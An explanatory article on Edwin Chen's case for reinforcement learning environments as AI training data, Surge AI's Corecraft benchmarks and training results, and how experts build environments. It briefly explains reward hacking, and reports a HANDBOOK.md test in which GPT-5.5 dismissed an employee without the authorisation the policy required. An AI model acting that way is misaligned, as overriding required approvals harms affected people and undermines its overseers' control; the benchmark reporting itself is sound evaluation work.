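# Edwin Chen on reinforcement learning environments as AI training data

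## Chen's claim and the training methods it compares

Edwin Chen is the founder and chief executive of Surge AI, an American company that sells human-made data to the developers of large language models. He studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at MIT and worked as a researcher at Google, Facebook and Twitter before starting Surge in 2020. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor-run company profile, Surge's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though OpenAI dropped the company in 2025. Surge's revenue in 2024 was $1.2 billion.

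In 2025 Chen began to argue publicly that the next stage of the AI training data business is the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace in which a model attempts long tasks and earns a reward for success. Chen made the argument most fully on 7 December 2025, in an interview with Lenny Rachitsky for the Lenny's Podcast episode *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*.

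Chen has a large financial interest in the argument. He owns about 75% of Surge, which had set up an internal organisation to build environments by September 2025 and, according to Contrary Research, was marketing them as its biggest product by August 2026. His description of the company has also changed with the market. He told Rachitsky that he had always hated the term "data labeling", and that he founded Surge because other suppliers stuck to simple work such as labelling images. But Chen (2020) advertised the young company in a blog post titled *Surge: Data Labeling You Can Trust*, whose list of services began with labelling millions of images and pieces of text every week.

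### Four ways of teaching a model

The methods Chen compares all belong to post-training, the training that shapes a language model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Chen put them in historical order and likened most of them to ways people learn. Preparing a company's profit-and-loss statement in a spreadsheet, a task similar to an example from the interview, illustrates how the methods differ.

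Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which came first, trains a model to imitate example answers. For the profit-and-loss statement, an accountant would prepare a correct version, perhaps showing the working, and training would make the model more likely to produce something similar given a similar request. Chen compares this to copying a master. The model sees only good finished work, so it learns nothing directly about its own mistakes.

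Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the answers that people prefer when they compare several. The model drafts two or more statements, and the accountant picks the best instead of writing one. Chen's analogy is a student who writes 55 essays and hears which one a reader liked most. Picking a favourite takes little effort but provides little information, and a careless reader may choose the draft with the nicer layout when both contain the same wrong total. Chen complains of this in public leaderboards, where he says visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and vote for the flashier one.

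Chen says rubrics and verifiers became very important only in the year or so before the interview. A rubric is an expert-written list of separate criteria for scoring an attempt. Often a second language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether the attempt meets each criterion. A verifier is an automatic check of a result, such as a software test. The accountant might now write criteria such as "leaves refunded orders out of revenue" and "explains the one-off legal cost", while a short program compares the net profit with the known correct figure. Chen likens this to being graded, with detailed feedback on where you went wrong. The analogy slightly overstates the detail of the feedback, because the criteria are usually combined into a single number, the reward, which training is designed to increase. An attempt that meets seven criteria out of ten might receive a reward of 0.7.

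With an RL environment, the expert also builds the setting in which the model works. In Chen's version of the finance example, an analyst creates the spreadsheet and the tools the model will need, such as a calculator and access to a Bloomberg terminal, which financial professionals use to look up market data. The reward might depend on whether cell B22 contains the right profit-and-loss figure, but nobody shows the model how to reach that figure. Chen offered no analogy at this point and just called environments a "hot new thing". A little later he suggested that the end goal of training might be "throwing you into the environment and just seeing how you evolve", with other kinds of learning happening inside the environment.

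This sequence mixes a training procedure (SFT), a way of scoring (rubrics) and a place to act (environments). RLHF is itself a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error that makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An environment is useful for RL only once a rubric or a verifier, such as the check on cell B22, scores what happens in it. Chen's newest stage therefore includes the previous one. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, acknowledge that RLHF came earlier and also used RL, but say people tend to treat it as a separate category, partly because it has involved less tool use.

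### Environment, task and reward

Chen defines an RL environment as a simulation of the real world. He compares building one to building a video game with a complete universe, where every character has a story and every business has data and working tools. His example is a start-up with Gmail messages, conversations in the chat program Slack, a list of open jobs in the project tracker Jira, proposed code changes on GitHub and a whole code base. Then Slack and the cloud service Amazon Web Services both go down, and the model has to work out what to do.

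Barber and Denain define an environment more exactly, as the actions a model can take, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents, and the context that determines what those actions do, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. They define a task as an instruction and a grader, which measures how far the model has met the objective.

In symbols, the environment fixes a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state *s′* when the model takes action *a* in state *s*. A task adds a starting state, an instruction and a scoring function *R*. One attempt produces a trajectory *τ*, the full record of the model's steps from the instruction to the final answer, and earns the reward *R(τ)*. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of *R(τ)* over many attempts. Traditional RL theory counts *R* as part of the environment. People in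 the trade use the word "environment" more loosely, some for one software container with one task in it and others for a large collection.

In the cloud failure example, the simulated start-up is the environment, and "Find out why the site went down and fix it" is the instruction for one task. Chen said the reward might depend on whether the model's repair passes a series of unit tests (small automatic checks of code) or whether the model writes a retrospective containing the right facts about what happened. These would train different behaviour, since a model could pass the tests with a lucky patch without identifying the cause, or write an accurate retrospective while the site stays down. The task's author has to decide which counts as success, and a poor choice leaves room for reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward without doing what the author wanted.

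One environment can serve many tasks. Barber and Denain found that a copy of Excel might support hundreds, whereas coding environments often hold only one each, because preparing a code repository is fairly cheap. Developers can also restart a simulation from the same point. Scale AI, a competitor of Surge, advertises environments that customers can reset and inspect between runs, so a model can attempt the same job many times without affecting live software.

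Chen favors reinforcement learning environments because he thinks models that seem capable on isolated problems fail at longer tasks. In December 2025 he said that models were good at calling a single tool or following a single instruction, but failed "catastrophically" when faced with confusing messages and unfamiliar tools, where a choice at step one affects what happens at step 50. A collection of single questions and answers cannot expose this kind of failure, because no answer affects a later step. Surge tests this claim in Corecraft, its simulation of a computer-parts retailer.

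### How much Chen claims

Chen told Rachitsky that reinforcement learning environments are the next stage of training, and that they complement earlier methods rather than make them obsolete. Rachitsky wondered whether this might be the last step before artificial general intelligence. Chen had said earlier in the conversation that he expects reaching it will require something beyond today's language models, and he thinks AI will need to learn in as many different ways as a great writer does.

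Even the modest version of Chen's claim suits his company's commercial interests. When Rachitsky asked what Surge does, Chen listed SFT, RLHF, rubrics, verifiers and RL environments as products. Surge benefits if customers start buying RL environments, the newest of these, and keep buying the others.

Chen's position seems to have been steady through 2025. According to a published summary of his No Priors interview, dated 31 July, he described a simulation of a salesperson's world, with email, Slack and customer records. He also doubted that environments would be enough alone, because a single reward may be too thin a signal for a long, complicated task. On 16 September, Biewald (2025), in *The Startup Powering The Data Behind AGI*, introduced an interview with Chen as covering, among other topics, how Surge builds "rich RL environments" to test models' reasoning. By 15 December, Unsupervised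 Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025) had given the subject its own chapter, "The Rise of RL Environments". In a 2026 interview with Every, which also compared training on datasets with training in environments, Chen described Surge's work as building "a kind of school for AGI".

### Whether the labs were shifting

The best-known figure comes from the technology news site The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. That is nearly as much as Surge's 2024 revenue. The figure comes from the buying side of the market, but the report describes only a discussion, not a purchase.

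Barber and Denain offer the broadest view of the trade, based on interviews with 18 people from environment start-ups, established AI labs and newer, smaller model developers. The sample includes both sellers and buyers, but many of the quotations come from founders who sell environments. Barber and Denain conclude that environments have become central to how leading labs train their models. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and the interviewees saw strong growth in those for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which are the kind Chen describes. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

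Those sums are small compared with the cost of computing, which helps explain the demand. Barber and Denain compare the reported $1 billion with a projected $19 billion or so for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to buy, while Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If that is roughly right, training on a bad task can waste more money on computing than it would cost to buy a good one.

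Scale AI says that nearly half of its new data training projects involve RL environments. The figure comes from a seller announcing a product line, and its wording is loose. A project may "involve" an environment without being mostly about one, and the share of revenue may differ from the share of projects. Taken at face value, the figure also means that more than half of the new projects involved no environment.

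Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In January, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the labs were intent on scaling up the computing they devote to RL. In July, Mercor, a rival of Surge that made its name by finding experts for AI labs, bought the start-up Deeptune to build training environments (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). By November, demand in China was also moving from labels to tasks, environments and verifiers, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Model developers had also become choosier, according to the article. They had begun to calculate the return on what they bought, test what each dataset contributed, and blacklist suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

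Nobody outside the labs seems to know how large the shift is in dollars. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the venture investor Brian Zhan puts the labs' budgets for environments in the billions but gives no breakdown. He is also arguing that the lasting value lies in rewards from real experiments and robots, and that environments made by people are too easy to game. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, and notes that no source separates out environments. Surge has published no revenue figure later than 2024, so its sales can't show how large the shift is either.

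Chen's other point, that the older methods are still used, has decent support. In October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to help teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that SFT had been growing, especially for teaching models to call tools in the middle of their reasoning. SFT needs only one good trajectory to imitate, while RL needs several attempts whose scores differ enough for training to favour the better ones. A founder said that labs behind the leaders tended to prefer SFT because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

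A lab can also use an environment to produce examples for SFT by letting a model attempt tasks in it and keeping the successful attempts. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers were using the company's environments for this or for RL, the founder said the question "would be pretty hard to answer".

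## Surge's Corecraft environment and what its tests found

Corecraft simulates an online shop that sells computer parts and custom-built PCs. Surge uses it to test and train models, which usually act as a customer support agent who helps customers and other employees. Surge has published two papers about Corecraft, and Chen is a co-author of both.

### How the simulated shop works

The shop contains more than 2,500 entities, or individual records, according to *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The 14 types of entity include customers, orders, products, support tickets, shipping records, warranty policies and help articles. The records refer to one another, so a model answering a question about one order may need to check its parts, the rules on which parts fit together, the warranty terms and any current promotion.

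Models access these records through 23 tools, which are functions a model calls by name with particular values. Some tools, such as `searchOrders`, only read the data, while others, such as `processReturn`, change it. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so a return the model processes shows up in its later searches but doesn't affect any other attempt.

Surge also included some of the mess of real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records. A search for orders gives at most ten results per call, with no warning that more exist. Mehta and colleagues say that every record and tool is there to support varied and difficult tasks, and size was not the main aim.

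One task shows how the parts work together. A customer named Penny Whitcomb usually buys graphics cards from Vortex Labs. She asks whether either of two models, the RX820L and the RX780, would work with the parts from her last order, and what each would cost her. Surge AI gives the correct sequence of calls:

1. `searchCustomers` finds her customer ID and her loyalty tier, which determines her price.
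2. `searchOrders` uses the ID to find the parts in her last order.
3. `searchProducts` looks up the two graphics cards.
4. `validateBuildCompatibility` checks the cards against the parts she already has.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Max all planned this correctly, but at the third step they searched for the brand "Vortex Labs" and got no results, because the database stores the name as "VortexLabs", without a space. No model could have known that in advance, so the task really tests how a model responds to the empty result. All three told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got no results at first, but it tried other searches and found the cards.

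This is a small case of the problem Chen describes, although four calls are far fewer than the 50 steps in his example.

### Five levels of ability

Surge published its first Corecraft study as a blog post on 3 November 2025. It tested nine models on 150 customer support tasks, and GPT-5 came first, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, January 2026) added models released since then. The best, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Lower-ranked models improved faster. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro reached 27%, up from 4%.

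Ritchie and colleagues read through the failed attempts and arranged the errors into five levels, from the most basic ability to the most advanced.

| Level | Ability | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool use: calling the right tool with sensible values | Asked for gold-tier customers with urgent tickets, Nova Pro entered "gold" as a customer ID |
| 2 | Planning: breaking a task into steps | Asked who had ordered a recalled product, Mistral Medium searched the orders without first looking up the product's ID |
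| 3 | Adaptability: changing the plan when something goes wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the empty "Vortex Labs" result |
| 4 | Groundedness: keeping to the facts at hand | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| 5 | Common sense: drawing inferences nobody has spelled out | GPT-5 didn't classify a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived |

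According to Ritchie and colleagues, weak models failed mostly at the first two levels and strong ones at the last two. They describe the hierarchy as empirically derived, but they published only examples of failures and left counting the failures at each level to future work. In an earlier blog post, Surge had more modestly called the hierarchy "only a first approximation".

Part of the pattern would appear even if the five abilities were unrelated. A model that can't fill in a search correctly never gets far enough to show poor common sense, so weak models will always seem to fail at the lower levels. The boundaries between levels are also loose. Entering "gold" as a customer ID counts as a tool-use failure, but Mistral Medium's very similar mistake of entering a product's name as a product ID counts as a planning failure.

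In its next round of tests, reported in February 2026, Surge AI found that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models at the time, had searched the shop's help articles six times with phrases such as "cooling fan not starting". Every search came back empty, and the model never tried just "fan", which would have found the right article. GPT-5.2 did the same on another task, with nine empty searches. These look like failures of adaptability, and they are another reason to doubt that strong models had mastered it.

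For now, the hierarchy is a useful way to sort errors. To test whether it is more than that, Surge could ask people to label failures without knowing which model produced them, then check whether models that do well at the higher levels rarely fail at the lower ones.

### Why the pass rates differ

The February 2026 tests launched Corecraft as a public benchmark, and the scores were much lower than in the first study. GPT-5.2 alone has four different results on Corecraft tasks:

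| Test | Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| First study, December 2025 update | High | 61% |
| Held-out tasks from the training experiment | Not stated | 24.77% |
| February 2026 benchmark, in the paper | High | 29.70% |
| February 2026 benchmark, in the blog post | Maximum | Above 40% |

Some of this comes from the reasoning effort setting, which affects how much text a model generates while working out what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 22.10% of the February tasks with its default settings, 26.20% at high effort and 30.80% at maximum effort. The last figure is the paper's highest because Mehta and colleagues did not include the maximum-effort run of GPT-5.2 that appears in the blog post.

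Surge also added tasks to the benchmark after the training experiment, so the held-out tasks and the February tasks are different sets.

Scoring may account for much of the rest. Ritchie and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it reached the correct final answer or completed the action, as judged against a rubric. Mehta and colleagues required an attempt to meet every criterion in the rubric. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Surge hasn't published results for the same attempts under both rules, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop comes from the scoring and how much from harder tasks.

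It is also hard to tell from a low pass rate how serious the failures are. In one February task, a customer wanted to return a faulty computer, and the shop allowed returns within 21 days of delivery. The order was marked "delivered", but the record gave no delivery date. Gemini 3 Flash apparently took the date from the shipment's ID number, ship-251105-676, and told the customer that the return period had ended. The computer had arrived eight days after that date, and the customer could still return it. GPT-5.2 used another tool to look up the missing date.

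### Newer models and harder environments

Chen said in December 2025 that models fail "catastrophically" at long tasks, and Corecraft scores have risen since. The best score in February 2026 was a little over 40%. By late 2026, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 74.4%.

Scores from the two dates may not be directly comparable, because Surge sometimes changes its benchmarks. On GDP.pdf, its test of reading professional documents, Surge listed GPT 6.1 Sol at 35% and then, about a week later, at 51.6% with the same settings. The Corecraft scores did not change that week. Surge also sells training data to some of the developers it ranks, and models trained on similar environments would probably do better on Corecraft.

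Surge has also built harder environments. HANDBOOK.md, from June 2026, has 65 tasks in which a model must follow a company policy document averaging 43 pages while it handles emails, spreadsheets and chat messages. A typical task takes 17 steps and 30 tool calls. In one task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee, but the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. Surge found that GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three attempts. In one attempt, it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. No model passed more than 25% of the tasks at launch, but by late 2026 the best score was 52.3%.

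The DAYJOB series, which began in September 2026, uses much longer assignments. Those in healthcare and finance take an expert 13.6 to 16.6 hours on average, according to Surge AI's *Research* page. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, met every criterion in 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. The model scores higher on the public leaderboard, at 48.3% and 42.5%, perhaps because the leaderboard allows a few missed criteria.

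The tax version is harder still. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) post of 27 October introduced 50 tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. In one assignment, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would preserve a large tax break, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. GPT 6 Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time. Surge has since released a law version and, on 3 December, an accounting version.

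These low scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary office work. Surge has an interest in finding tasks that models can't yet do, because developers will pay to train on them. In some of its benchmarks, it openly selects for such tasks. It built each task in sudo L7, its software engineering benchmark, around a point where a leading model had failed. For GDP.pdf, it kept questions only if two strong models got them wrong.

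Chen's remark was already too sweeping for the best models on Corecraft when he made it, since GPT-5.2 was completing 61% of the first study's tasks that month. It is even less accurate for them now, though it still fits some longer professional work, such as the tax assignments.

### Training a model on Corecraft

Models make mistakes when tested in Corecraft, but Chen's business depends on the further claim that practising there makes them better. To test this, Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an openly available Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They split Corecraft's tasks at random, using 1,000 for training and holding back 150 to measure the result.

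For each training task, the model made 16 separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the shop. An LLM judge then scored every final response by the share of rubric criteria it met. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against the others in its group. In the standard version, an attempt with reward *rᵢ* gets an advantage of

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

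Suppose four of the 16 attempts score 0.9 and the other twelve score 0.5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the better attempts each have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Older methods often train a second network to predict how well the model should do, but GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. Mehta and colleagues also used clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model.

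If all 16 attempts earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The method also normally gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless search in a good attempt becomes more likely along with the useful steps. These errors should mostly cancel out over many attempts, but the equal credit is one reason for Chen's earlier doubt that a single reward is enough for a long task.

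After one pass through the 1,000 tasks, or about 16,000 attempts, GLM 4.6's pass rate on the held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. That put it above Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and about level with GPT-5.1 at high effort (36.86%). The paper gives no margin of error. With only 150 held-out tasks, the choice of tasks alone could easily shift a pass rate by several points, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. GLM 4.6's 11-point gain is probably real, because it compares the same model on the same tasks.

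Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training. In one task, the original model didn't consistently pick out orders placed within 30 days of a support ticket, while the trained model compared the dates explicitly. The model also got better at doing the steps of a PC repair in the right order and at writing emails that told customers what to do next.

They then tried the trained model on tests from outside Surge:

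| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Several function calls in one turn | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The τ²-Bench result is the least surprising, since that test also involves customer service for a shop. Toolathlon better tests whether the training carried over to other work, because its 108 tasks include grading assignments and managing cloud software. Mehta and colleagues ran the benchmark three times through its private evaluation service. The number of tasks that the model passed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, which suggests that it became more reliable as well as more capable. But the trained model still passed only 8.3% of attempts at tasks involving Notion,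 a note-taking application, and never passed the same Notion task in all three runs.

### Whether realism explains the gains

The experiment is good evidence that training in Corecraft improved this one model, including on some unfamiliar work. It is much weaker evidence that the improvement came from what Surge says makes Corecraft special, its realism and its expert-written tasks and rubrics. To test that, Surge would have to train the same model for the same length of time in a simpler environment, or with simpler rubrics, and compare the results. Mehta and colleagues leave comparisons with synthetic tasks, simplified rubrics and less complex records to future work, along with trying other base models.

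Without such a comparison, readers can't rule out that much of the gain comes from practising with tools in any reasonable setting. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier project, ToolRL, in which GRPO training also helped models with unfamiliar uses of tools.

Surge has become somewhat more careful in explaining the transfer. In *Corecraft*, an abstract for a machine learning workshop, Mehta (2026) wrote "We attribute this transfer to three design principles", meaning expert rubrics, realistic workflows and a world built around its tasks. In the third version of the full paper, Mehta and colleagues say only that they believe these properties "are consistent with the observed transfer". That version's abstract still ends by suggesting that quality, diversity and realism are "key factors", which is a stronger claim than the experiment can support.

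In May 2026, Surge ran a second experiment in a different set of environments, training a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. Surge explained that held-out tasks are a weak test because they share the tools, graders and templates of the training tasks, so a model that has learned the quirks of one environment can still do well on them. The same limitation applies to the 11-point gain in Corecraft.

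The Qwen model was too weak to learn from RL alone, so Surge first used SFT to help it do more of the tasks. Giving credit for each criterion, rather than only for complete success, also helped by raising the share of training tasks that produced any reward in four attempts from 16.8% to 82.7%. After both stages of training, the model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on a newer version of BFCL.

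The smaller gains on outside tests suggest that some of the improvement was specific to Surge's environments. Even the Toolathlon figure may overstate how well the training carries over to other tasks. The training tasks don't overlap with the public benchmark, but Surge calls the collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", which suggests that they resemble it. In August, Surge AI reported that the same Qwen model also gained 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, after training on 363 office tasks that included no coding.

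Surge's rival Mercor has found a similar effect with its own tasks. Mercor trained a version of GLM-4.7 on professional assignments, and Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, found that the model also improved on three other benchmarks, including Toolathlon. Mercor sells training data too, so this isn't a neutral check. But if a competitor's environments produce the same kind of gain, the benefit probably comes from practising long tasks with tools in general, and Surge hasn't yet shown how much Corecraft's particular design adds.

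## What human experts do when they build an environment

An expert who builds an environment invents the assignment, the records and tools the model will use, and the test of whether it succeeded. Under the older training methods, an expert writes an answer for the model to copy or judges the answers it gives.

In Chen's interview on Lenny's Podcast, the host, Rachitsky, described the old job as a physics PhD talking to a model, correcting it and writing rubrics. Rachitsky then gave an example heard elsewhere, in which a financial analyst gives the model an Excel spreadsheet and asks it to work out the profit and loss. Chen agreed and added details. The analyst might create the spreadsheet and the tools for completing it, so the model has to learn to use a Bloomberg terminal and a calculator. To decide the reward, Chen might download the finished spreadsheet and check whether cell B22 holds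 the correct profit-and-loss number, or whether the second tab contains a certain piece of information.

The analyst doesn't have to write out the working. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which hosts a public hub for environments, sees this as an advantage over SFT. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Brown argues that a builder who can assess answers doesn't have to supply every solution in advance.

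Experts who build an environment often still write rubrics, as they did for Corecraft's tasks. Rachitsky also suggested that the analyst would do this work "instead of just sitting around writing rubrics", which goes too far.

### Growing a simulated company

Few financial analysts could program a working copy of a Bloomberg terminal, so engineers and experts share the work. Surge AI says it "grows" its environments because real organisations evolve and nobody designs them from the top down. Surge first sets up a framework that keeps the records and their relationships consistent. Contributors who know the field then add records and tasks based on their experience of the job.

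In one Corecraft task, a customer's order for a gaming PC has triggered a compatibility warning, and the model has to find the problem and the cheapest fix. Whoever writes the task needs some experience with such orders to think of a realistic mismatch between processor, motherboard and memory. They also need a framework in which every part's record includes the details needed to check compatibility.

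Surge's rival Mercor works in a similar way. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a legal environment Mercor had published. Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote up a scenario from a real project and outlined its data room, the documents they would have worked from, including the file sizes. Models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded them into a copy of Google Workspace. One task asks the model to compare two companies' maximum liability under a petroleum law, using whatever it can find in the workspace.

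### What Chen means by quality

Chen's favourite illustration of good data is an eight-line poem about the moon. A careless supplier would check only that it is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Chen wants to know whether the imagery is subtle, whether the poem surprises the reader and whether it teaches something about moonlight. He says there are a thousand ways to write such a poem and that no short checklist covers them.

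Surge therefore tries to find people who can recognise the difference. Chen says the company collects thousands of signals about its workers, including their keystrokes, how fast they answer and how reviewers rate them. It also trains models on the workers' output and checks whether the models improve. He compares this to Google ranking web pages, which involves both removing spam and finding the best page. Someone who is good at technical documentation may be poor at poetry, so Surge matches people to projects based on their record.

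The moon poem fits awkwardly with the finance example, since the check on cell B22 is the kind of box-ticking that Chen complains about. Such a check works for a profit figure, which is either right or wrong, but less well for a memo or a story. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge's work on RL environments, argues that automated judges and mechanical checklists can't reliably capture good writing, according to a 2026 speaker profile (AI Engineer, *Nick Heiner*). In Hemingway-bench, a writing test that Heiner helped develop, professional writers compare texts without knowing which model produced them, which is much closer to the older job of picking the better answer.

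Chen objects to the term "data labeling" because it suggests labelling cat photos and drawing boxes around cars. He prefers to compare Surge's work to raising a child, which involves teaching values and creativity as well as facts. Others in the trade still use the term. The summary of Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Brown and a colleague, for example, calls environment construction "the new data labeling".

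Chen has a point about the skill involved, at least for the legal and financial work. But the correct value for B22 is still a label in the ordinary sense, a right answer that a person has attached to an example. Some of the other work is fairly routine. Kourabi and Patel describe companies that hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, then sell the copies to labs.

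### Prices, skills and difficulty

A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, but Barber and Denain heard that especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000 in rare cases. The simulated software costs extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to perhaps $300,000 for a faithful replica of something like Slack. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much as shared use.

Foody gives a wider range for Mercor's tasks, from $50 to $10,000. He says a task that takes ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. He also expects labs to want tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If building one took an expert 100 hours, the wages alone would be $15,000 at the same rate.

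A founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and expert-level prompting were more important for creating tasks than knowledge of machine learning. A researcher at one of the newer labs suggested that a heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do.

Finding those limits matters because GRPO needs attempts with different scores, so a task has to be hard without being impossible. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

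*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model has a 2% pass rate on a task, the chance of at least one success is about 28% in 16 attempts, 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. A very hard task can therefore be useful to a lab that runs many attempts and nearly useless to one that runs few. Partial credit, which Surge gave in the Corecraft experiment, reduces the need for a full success because two failed attempts can still earn different scores.

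If a model's pass rate on a task is zero, the task may be very hard or it may be broken. One way to check is to have a second expert solve it without seeing the answer. A lab might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks become too easy as models improve, so the experts have to write harder ones.

One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. Another interviewee worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the job. Keystroke records like Surge's could presumably help catch them. There is also a lot of work to check. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, roughly as many as 5,000 full-time employees would.

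Heiner's rule for checking a task is that the grader should test everything the instruction asks for, and the instruction should mention everything the grader enforces. In the finance example, a model could calculate the profit correctly and still fail because the instruction didn't tell it to put the number in B22.

### Whether models need human teachers until AGI

Rachitsky asked Chen whether AI would ever be so smart that it no longer needed human experts. Chen said that wouldn't happen until AGI, almost by definition, because a model that falls short of AGI still has more to learn. He thinks AGI is probably a decade or more away, which would mean long-lasting demand for Surge's work.

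The definition implies that models will have more to learn, but they might learn it from software tests, laboratory experiments or other models rather than from people. Chen's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that people are the only good source of at least some of what remains to be learned.

Foody says that in most fields, only humans can measure what lies beyond a model's current abilities, because a model judging its own slide deck is like a student marking their own homework. If Mercor asked Claude Fable to write the criteria for its own mistakes, the model might get half of them wrong, which would be too noisy for training. But Foody allows several exceptions. A program can check answers in mathematics and some coding. In cybersecurity, one model can attack while another defends. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one has written.

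Those exceptions already cover a good deal of what labs train on. Human experts are also limited, because they can only measure a skill reliably if they can tell good work from bad. Suppose a model became better at tax planning than any tax adviser but remained poor at running a customer support desk. It wouldn't be AGI, but advisers might have little left to teach it about tax. Zhan objects more broadly that humans form opinions rather than measurements, and that the simulators they build share their limitations.

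Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, though, so experts may remain useful for some time after models overtake them. Experts also contribute preferences as well as skill. A shop's owner decides how generous its refunds should be, and a model can't discover the right policy by experiment without asking the owner. Models might need that kind of guidance even after AGI. Human teaching seems more likely to shrink field by field than to follow the path Chen's argument implies, continuing in every field until AGI and then stopping.

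### Environments built by software

Researchers have already trained models in software-generated environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 1,000 environments for everyday scenarios, each backed by a database. Models trained only in these environments also did well on three benchmarks that the training wasn't tailored to. Hugging Face's *Environments*, a catalogue of ready-made environments, lists the collection as having 10,000 tasks. The catalogue also includes FinQA, where models answer financial questions using companies' annual filings, a task similar to Rachitsky's example.

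Some open collections are much larger. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* combines more than 365,000 tasks from 23 existing sets, the largest of which has over 83,000. The tasks cover software engineering, work in a computer terminal and web research, where a program can often check the result. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical blog post on automated construction, calls the verifier the most important part of an environment. Automation has so far gone furthest where verifiers are easiest to write, which leaves more work for experts in law or management.

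Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *PhantomEnvironments*. They used simple rules to generate fictional worlds of people connected by family and friendship, with a short article about each person. A model had to search the articles to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Neither a person nor a language model wrote the questions, and a program worked out the correct answers.

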